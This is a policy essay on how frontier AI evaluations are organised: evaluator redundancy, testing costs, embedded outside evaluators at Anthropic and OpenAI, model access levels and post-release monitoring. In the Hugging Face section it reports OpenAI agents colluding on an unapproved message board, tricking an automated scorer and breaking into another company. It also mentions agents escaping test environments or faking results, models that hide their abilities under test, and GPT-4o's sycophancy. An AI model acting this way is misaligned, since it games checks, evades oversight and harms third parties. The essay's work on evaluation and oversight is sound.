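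Bunn made the point by changing one assumption. In Sagan's illustration, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards are then 60% effective each, three are 45% effective each, and six are completely useless. Bunn tried taking off 15% of what remained instead of 15 points, then only 5%. He also tried a version in which a lone guard is just 10% effective and each new colleague at first makes everyone better by a fifth. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the force as a whole stops an attack this often:

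| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each | From 10%, times 1.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Under the first assumption, a facility should stop at two guards. Under the second, it gains little from hiring more than four, and under the last, it should keep hiring. Bunn found the first assumption the least plausible because people experienced in guarding such facilities often use large forces, but he had no public data on the true shape of the curve. The table could equally describe evaluators. To predict whether a third evaluator will help, a developer needs to know how much less effort each one makes when another is added, and the argument from shirking doesn't provide that number.

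Guards and evaluators might also be more effective in larger numbers. Some guards told interviewers that they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. Similarly, an evaluator who finds a danger two days before a launch may expect the company to overrule a lone objection, but may press harder if a second evaluator has found the same danger. Bunn also notes that a larger force makes it possible to require two people to be present for critical tasks, which helps against traitors. Having two evaluators could allow the same rule for handling a model's weights.

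His other objection is that "effectiveness" means little until someone specifies the threat the guards must stop. Nuclear regulators therefore set a *design basis threat*, a defined number of attackers with defined abilities, and require each site to be able to defeat it. A developer could likewise specify the threat each of its safety claims covers. One test may be enough to show that a novice with an ordinary account can't get useful help with a pathogen, but four may be too few if the claim also covers a trained team with stolen weights.

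Bunn also proposed measuring how the size of a guard force affects its performance, using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged with equipment like that used in laser tag. He thought people independent of the guards should design these exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Developers could run a similar test by planting a fault in a test model and sending it to one, two or four evaluators.

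Without such data, *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation. An earlier version of the paper modelled officials who hire more guards whenever security seems too low. Traitors alone were enough to make this backfire. Security rose at first but fell again before reaching its target, and officials responded by hiring still more guards. Shirking wasted effort and made the problem with traitors worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to traitors.

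The simulation contains no data from real facilities, so it mostly shows what follows from its assumptions. Its results depend heavily on the assumption that officials' capacity to supervise guards stays the same as the force grows, which makes it increasingly easy for traitors to get in. A developer that doubled its outside evaluators without adding anyone to vet them, manage their access and read their reports would have the same problem. The case against adding evaluators is weaker when there is enough supervision.

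Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, distinguished a system as engineers design it from the same system as people operate it. Designs rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice. For instance, a testing plan may list two independent biology evaluations, and it would still list two if the same engineer set up both in the final week and the second team read the first team's results before starting. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was to make us feel safe.

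This supports Sagan, but Carroll also credits people with adapting to surprises and weaknesses that the designers didn't foresee. A second evaluator might notice something strange that neither team was asked to look for. A plan that counts only listed failure modes leaves out this benefit, so a developer who cut the second evaluator would lose it without knowing.

### What each added evaluation costs

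Shirking is hard to measure, but shortages of time and resources for testing are easy to see. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks, as they had before. Researchers often share a single connection with a capped number of requests, so they quickly run out and can't finish a large evaluation before release. Bigger tests also use more computing power, which is making some of them too expensive to build.

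When evaluations share a cap on runs, an extra test of one risk can weaken the test of another. Suppose the cap is 500 long runs, and the developer cares about two bad behaviours, each of which appears in 1% of runs. Each behaviour has one evaluator, who gets 250 runs. The chance that an evaluator never sees the behaviour they are looking for is 0.99^250, or about 8%.

Now the developer adds two more evaluators for the first behaviour and divides the runs equally, so each of the four gets 125. The three evaluators looking for the first behaviour have 375 runs between them and miss it only 2% of the time. But the one evaluator looking for the second has half as many runs as before and misses it 28% of the time. If the developer tolerates at most a 10% chance of missing each behaviour, the original two evaluations were sufficient but these four are not.

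Someone who favours overlap would reply that the developer should raise the cap. That seems right, if incomplete, since the developer sets it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so evaluators have to keep good relations with them. He thought this led to short testing windows and limited access. If he is right, evaluators have too little access mostly because nobody can make companies provide more, and a stronger rule could change that without any tests being cut.

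Expert time is harder to increase. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier models, so it has an interest in how much outside testing people expect. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people yet have both deep knowledge of a subject and skill at drawing out a model's abilities. Paying two teams to run the same biology test may therefore take the only available specialists away from a test that nobody has run.

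Some tests need expensive materials too. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark that used serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a developer probably can't afford two independent sets of flaws.

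Evaluations also take time from the developer's own safety staff, who have to answer questions, find documents and fix what the evaluators discover. These staff often also run the safeguards being checked. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) put the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days, while a formal audit often takes several weeks. They warn that auditing too often raises costs and leads to "assurance fatigue".

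### When the test does the damage

According to Farnam Street, an emergency safety device at the Fermi nuclear reactor broke off and blocked a pipe that carried coolant to the core. Evaluations of frontier models are also safety measures that can cause harm, because a test of a dangerous ability has to let the model use it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation firm Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims would cause harm in training or internal tests, before any customer had it. Chan told Axios that tighter sandboxes and more monitoring help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

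Some evaluations are riskier because of how they work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may give outside assessors a version with fewer safeguards than the public one, which makes the assessors' security more important. EquiStamp's plan for a harder hacking test shows another risk. One company dismissed the cost of buying unpublished software flaws and suggested letting its model search for new ones on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the model would be looking for flaws in software that people use.

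Sharing responsibility for an evaluation makes accidents more likely. Suppose one firm builds a simulated network for a hacking test, a second supplies the model, and a third runs the test. Each may assume that another has checked whether the network is cut off from the internet. A single owner would have to check, or have someone else check, before the test begins.

But the danger depends more on what the tests let the model do, and how often, than on how many organisations run them. One owner who runs 400 hacking exercises in a badly sealed environment may do more harm than four owners who each run 50 in well-sealed ones. A second set of written virology questions doesn't add to this danger, because a model can't break into anything by answering them. A developer worried about accidents should limit and supervise the dangerous tests, and can add as many harmless ones as it finds useful.

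### Giving each question an owner

Banks and other large companies have a standard way of dividing responsibility for risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies it to AI developers. The first line is the managers who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line helps them manage those risks, and monitors and challenges how they do it. The third line is internal audit, which independently assesses whether the other two are working and reports to the board. Schuett assigns ultimate responsibility for AI risk to the senior executives in charge of products or research.

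For example, the research lead who trained the model could be responsible for finding out whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. A separate risk team would challenge the design of the test, and internal audit would check that both did their jobs and that the board saw the result. Only the research lead would have to produce the answer, so none of the three could assume that another was doing its part.

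The model's critics doubt that this works. Schuett quotes the complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", which is aimed at the three lines themselves. Managers in the first line may also have more to gain from profit than from caution, and the second line may see only what the first chooses to show it. In a 2015 survey, 75% of internal audit professionals whose answers were counted said their organisation used the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

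Some evidence also supports internal audit. Schuett cites a survey of audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited and unaudited parts of the same company. Managers of the audited parts perceived a greater fall in risk. The survey was small and measured what managers believed, and none of these studies was about frontier AI.

Schuett's later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), recommends a "combined assurance" approach, in which a company coordinates its internal and external checks. He acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company would own the plan and the method, and outside specialists would do some of the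 work. They warn that unclear roles in such an arrangement can lead to duplicated work and confusion over who has to fix what the auditors find.

Naming an owner for an evaluation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit agency that had written policies and a risk register but still failed to fix known flaws, which attackers then used in a 2017 data breach. At an AI developer, the owner of an evaluation would need the authority to delay a launch, or at least to take an objection directly to the board.

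The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside evaluators complement a developer's internal work but can't replace it. They can supply expertise the developer lacks, in which case an outsider may be the natural owner of the question. They can check the developer's own evaluation by repeating tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning, which leaves the developer as the owner. Or they can examine the same risk with their own methods, which is the overlap that this position tries to limit. The Forum suggests that targeted checks may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that a model close to one might also benefit from the independent methods. It seems reasonable to allow this overlap for models close to a threshold.

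Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, studied nine regulatory systems in other industries to work out which outsiders should do which evaluations and audits. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit security and governance and run tests that only send the model requests. This would need many public staff, possibly hundreds in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US.

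*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to making that choice. It lists eight criteria, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: what expertise the work takes, whether it involves secret information, how urgent it is, and whether the people designing the test have good reason to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else could verify that it works.

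Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria in two steps, first asking who can develop the evaluation and then which of those candidates are fast and independent enough. A company with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body would notice that the company's test didn't work. Thurnherr and colleagues choose a government institute to test whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because that test may need classified information and deep access.

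For their other two examples, a study of whether a model helps people work towards a biological weapon with unclassified information and a test of misuse for hacking, they recommend that public bodies fund several third parties rather than choose a single developer, and possibly require AI companies to develop tests as well. They also worry that a government institute could lose its funding and become a "single point of failure". They evidently think that some questions need more than one evaluator, though their criteria are a good way to find an owner.

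The two ideas are compatible if the owner of a question doesn't have to run every relevant test. A named executive could be responsible for finding out whether a model helps novices make pathogens, and commission two teams to test it. If the teams disagreed, the executive would have to explain to the board which one to believe. This would make clear who is accountable if the tests missed a danger, though the teams would still know about each other and might have to share a capped connection.

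## The case for putting outside evaluators inside development

Outside evaluators usually get a model in the last weeks before release, when its training is nearly finished and staff may already be using it. METR and Apollo Research want outsiders to start earlier and work inside the company. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access as an employee while the model is still in development.

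### Why the last weeks may be too late

If Hobbhahn of Apollo is right that a model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal testing, testing only the finished model would be too late to prevent that harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a schedule in which testing can begin during training, once a model outperforms the best earlier models on general benchmarks.

Things can also go wrong outside the model. Suppose a model in internal use finds a password it shouldn't have. Whether harm follows depends on whether the password still works, whether a monitor flags the attempt, and whether anyone reads the flag promptly. An evaluator who only exchanges messages with the model learns nothing about these things. In its October proposal, METR therefore asks for access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, similar to what an employee studying the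 same questions would have, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model that can recognise tests could behave well until release. It concluded that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Evaluators working inside the company can also partly address the problem by reading transcripts of ordinary internal work, where the model had less reason to suspect a test.

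Outside evaluators could also assess evidence that developers don't want to publish. A developer may have good evidence that its training didn't reward deception, but publishing that evidence would reveal how it trains its models. Apollo Research suggests that an independent evaluator could read the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. It concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders. But it thinks that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, takes different skills, which one evaluator could build across several companies. This would work only if such assessments became normal practice. Apollo would do some of these assessments, so it has an interest in recommending them.

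### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking one of OpenAI's own hacking tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

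In the test, ExploitGym, an automated scorer judged the agents' solutions. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the activity on the board was about tricking the scorer into passing "impossible" exercises. The attack grew out of this work, and the agents seem to have launched it mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI also said in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued past 13 July. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control, explained that both matters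 fell outside the terms of the independent investigation. Nearly all the data the investigators analysed came from 7 to 13 July.

The investigation was small. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, and Mother Jones reports that they were initially given only two days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

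In the table of who tests and when, this breach falls under internal evaluation before release, and an evaluation caused it. A government institute testing a model through early access probably would not have noticed the breach, because it could not have seen OpenAI's network or the hundreds of agents talking to one another. Monitoring after release would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

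Internal monitoring of training had the best chance, because agents had been using unapproved boards for about two months before the attack. An embedded evaluator reading training transcripts in May or June might also have come across a board and asked why isolated agents had one. But OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access as any outsider would, and agents were still using a board in July. Access helps only if someone looks in the right place and someone with authority acts on what they find.

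A much narrower evaluation might also have worked, such as a security team from inside or outside the company spending a week checking whether agents in the test could reach each other or the internet. The breach is therefore strong evidence for evaluating models and sandboxes before internal use, but weaker evidence that outsiders need to work inside the company for months.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. An evaluator that already had staff and computers inside the company could start such an investigation sooner.

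### What Anthropic agreed to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The details were difficult to negotiate. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

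Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic worries about sharing architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it generally tries to share them when the assessment requires it. Other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects, can't see the embedded team's work.

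METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended, though the partnership is at an early stage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions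 early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the terms gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

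Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal.

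Apollo's access to OpenAI's development work has considerable limits. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see relevant code, data and training results, and can send requests to intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

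METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second test of the company's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, and will publish some of what it learns.

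The table compares four arrangements whose published terms are fairly specific.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams can, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Its own assessments, without approval; redactions in fixed categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
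| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, training records and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts, for six weeks | Results on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the team will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. This restriction matters a great deal to the case for putting outside evaluators inside development. If the team found that the model deceived its users, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it, because it will receive the full report, but the public wouldn't learn of it from the published version.

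Apollo faces a different restriction. Under its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

For alignment, these agreements provide the overlap that some evaluators want, because Apollo, METR and Transluce will all study it at OpenAI with different methods and data. The programme does little to address weapons risks, since its first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

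### What more access lets an outsider conclude

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels (AL1 to AL3), which cover both access to a model and information about it. AL1 is black-box access (requests and answers only) with minimal information. AL2 adds substantial information and a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. AL3 adds the rest of the internals, the ability to retrain the model, and comprehensive information about how the developer built and protected it.

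An evaluator at AL1 can show that a danger exists by getting the model to produce it, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the danger is absent. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks 50 times has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing that answer. At AL2, the evaluator could read the 2% directly from the model's probabilities.

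Those probabilities don't help if the model is hiding what it can do. At AL3, an evaluator can train the model further on similar questions and see whether its performance jumps, which would suggest that the earlier score understated its abilities. If the model still fails after a serious attempt at retraining, the evaluator has more reason to think it can't do the task, though another method might still succeed.

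Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for step changes or when a release decision depends on the result. They believe these levels correspond to the EU Code's three standards for appropriate access: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. If so, a signatory could sometimes satisfy the Code with AL1.

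Developers can give evaluators deeper access without handing over a copy of the model. They can provide many of the same tools through an interface that keeps the weights on their computers, and can log everything evaluators do. This weakens the argument that extra evaluators make leaks more likely. Some risk remains, since an evaluator who sees detailed probabilities might work out the model's size and parts of its design.

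Embedding is different from deep model access. Transluce will be able to read models' raw reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues still count as black-box access, and Apollo will query unfinished versions of models. Both will learn far more than an ordinary outside tester, but neither's published terms clearly include AL3 access. Goodfire may have the deepest view of the models' internals, but it will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

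A second scale, the AI Assurance Levels, runs from AAL-1 to AAL-4 and rates how much confidence an audit provides. The audits cover the company as well as the model, including internal use, information security and how managers make safety decisions. The scale's designers recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would provide more confidence, but auditors need better technical methods to reach them.

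The difference between the lower and upper levels matters most if a company might mislead its auditor. A reviewer who works from documents and interviews has to take many answers in good faith, so the conclusion is only as reliable as those answers. A week of AL3 access to a model wouldn't fix this, because the evaluator could say a good deal about the model but little about whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

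### First results

None of the teams that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November appears to have published an embedded assessment by late November. Transluce was not due to start until early December. The available evidence comes from earlier work with similar access.

The best example is a trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, described in Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

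Two people found these faults in three weeks, in procedures that no test of a finished model would have examined. This is good evidence that embedding evaluators can reveal things other evaluations miss. Embedding did less to inform the public, which got only a broad summary while OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

METR's report of 5 November on the pace of work at Anthropic shows what internal data can add. Anthropic supplied the data over about 11 weeks, and METR also interviewed staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Anthropic had reported in its card for Opus 5.5 that it found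 no sustained doubling it could attribute to AI. These statements could both be true, since AI may have caused much of a doubling but not all of it. METR could hardly have produced its estimate by sending requests to Opus 5.5 for ten business days.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this project was separate from the embedded programme. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

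Outside evaluators can do some useful work without an office at the developer or access to the model. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, evaluators read Anthropic's February argument and some non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A developer with little money for evaluation might reasonably start with this kind of review.

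### Can six people keep up?

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that employee-level access gives the team as much material as an employee sees, and that the team has to read it while designing its own evaluations. Anthropic compares itself with large banks, which get whole teams of resident examiners.

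Suppose a training run produces 100,000 transcripts, and 100 of them show agents using a secret message board. A team that reads 500 transcripts at random has about a 61% chance of missing all 100. To get that chance below 5%, it would have to read about 3,000.

AI readers could help even if they are not very good. Suppose one reads everything, flags half of the 100 bad transcripts, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The team would then have about 1,050 flagged transcripts, including 50 real cases. By reading 500 of those at random, it would expect to find about 24. (All these numbers are invented.)

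The calculation assumes that the AI reader's mistakes are random. If the AI reader never recognises this kind of message board, the team won't find any in the flagged transcripts. Greenblatt said that the AI analyses in the Hugging Face investigation were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. So a small team can cover more than Krell's objection suggests, but it should still read some unflagged transcripts itself.

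The summer trial also suggests that a small team can do well on a narrow question. The objection applies more strongly to asking six people to judge a whole company. Krell himself would rather have the METR arrangement than not have it, and he wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities.

### Money and permission

Accenture's role raises doubts about independence. Anthropic will pay for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' open letter of September opposes such ties, and Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include financial independence. Accenture is large and has many other clients, so it may have less to lose from a critical report than a small firm would, but it would still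 be criticising a business partner.

Goodfire's independence is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the help. A developer choosing a set of evaluations could count Goodfire's work as valuable internal research without giving it full credit as an independent check.

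The non-profits have fewer ties of this kind. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and computing credit from the companies. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Evaluators still need money to pay their staff, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* that the field needs a viable business model.

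Unpaid evaluators still depend on the company's cooperation. Bank examiners answer to a regulator, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an arrangement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided.

Publication rights give evaluators some protection. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the board committee. A company that cut off access after a bad finding would then have to explain why. That could deter a company worried about its reputation, but evaluators would still have no right to access.

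### Talking to employees

Documents often leave out what staff know about a system's weaknesses, so embedded evaluators need staff to talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI made those conversations harder. The company fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

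It isn't clear from the public evidence which account is right. But the dispute could discourage staff from talking even if OpenAI's account is correct. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, OpenAI would need to tell employees clearly what they can discuss, and with whom.

Apollo's terms do this partly by restricting conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that outside researchers need to be able to interview employees because employees help them find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved, and that there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI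 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Neither provision is much help to someone who wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators without being forced to. But he argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

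The terms support him. Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says that assessors will get deep access to the tools and models most important for the claims they check. That access may be enough to check a narrow claim, such as whether one training run rewarded deception, but it is less suited to finding a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access than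 in their pilot, but have not settled the details.

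## The case for relying more on evidence after release

The main reason to rely more on evidence from after release is that customers bring a model problems, languages and moods that nobody included in a test plan, while embedded evaluators study the questions in their agreements. This evidence includes records of how people use the model, their reports of harm, and flaws that outside researchers find.

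Proponents mostly want evidence from after release in addition to earlier testing. Moving staff and money from the weeks before launch to the months after goes further, and makes sense only for failures that would be acceptable to discover late.

### What only real use can show

Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, estimated that general-purpose AI systems had reached about a billion people in tens of languages. He doubted that any company's testers spoke all of those languages fluently.

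Rare failures are also more likely to appear after release, because the public has far more conversations with a model than testers do. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing such an answer. If the public has 50 million conversations a day, it will get about 50 on the first day, though someone still has to notice them and recognise what is wrong.

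Some harms don't exist until many people use a model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of hiring. If one employer screens CVs with a biased model, an applicant it rejects can try elsewhere. If most employers use the same model, the applicant may be unfairly rejected by all of them. Testing the model could reveal the bias, but not how many employers use the model.

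Monitoring in other industries has an encouraging but mixed record. The US Food and Drug Administration combines doctors' observations with data on whole populations, and can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market. Accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action.

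### Who holds the data

Stein and colleagues divide the evidence into three kinds, which different organisations hold.

| Kind of data | Who usually holds it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage: which companies build on a model, in which industries, and how heavily | Model hosts, which run the model on their servers | Over-reliance on one model in a critical industry; where to look for harm |
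| Application use: what people do with a particular product | The product's developer, and often the host | Misuse, unplanned uses, how much the product acts through tools such as a web browser |
| Impacts and incidents: harm, near misses and wider social effects | Affected people, regulators, researchers, public databases | Whether anyone came to harm, and who |

One company can hold more than one kind of usage data. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so it sees usage both as a host and as a product operator. When Duolingo built a language-learning product on GPT-4, it received the learners' data, and the model's host processed that data too.

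No single kind of evidence is enough to show that a model caused harm. In the hiring example, the host could see that hundreds of employers use the model, but perhaps not what they use it for. The company that makes the screening software could see how the model scored each CV. Only a survey of applicants, or the employers' records, would show who failed to get a job. Stein and colleagues want governments to help link the three kinds of evidence, because companies have little incentive to share data and researchers usually see only what is public.

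### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users finding a fault that a developer's checks had missed is now an old one, involving GPT-4o when it was the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

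The update had done well in almost every check before launch. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the new version with the old one by giving it to a small number of users, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users rather than ordinary ones, such as a lonely person asking for advice.

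Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They were concerned mainly about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between acting on their unease and trusting the good results from users. It launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

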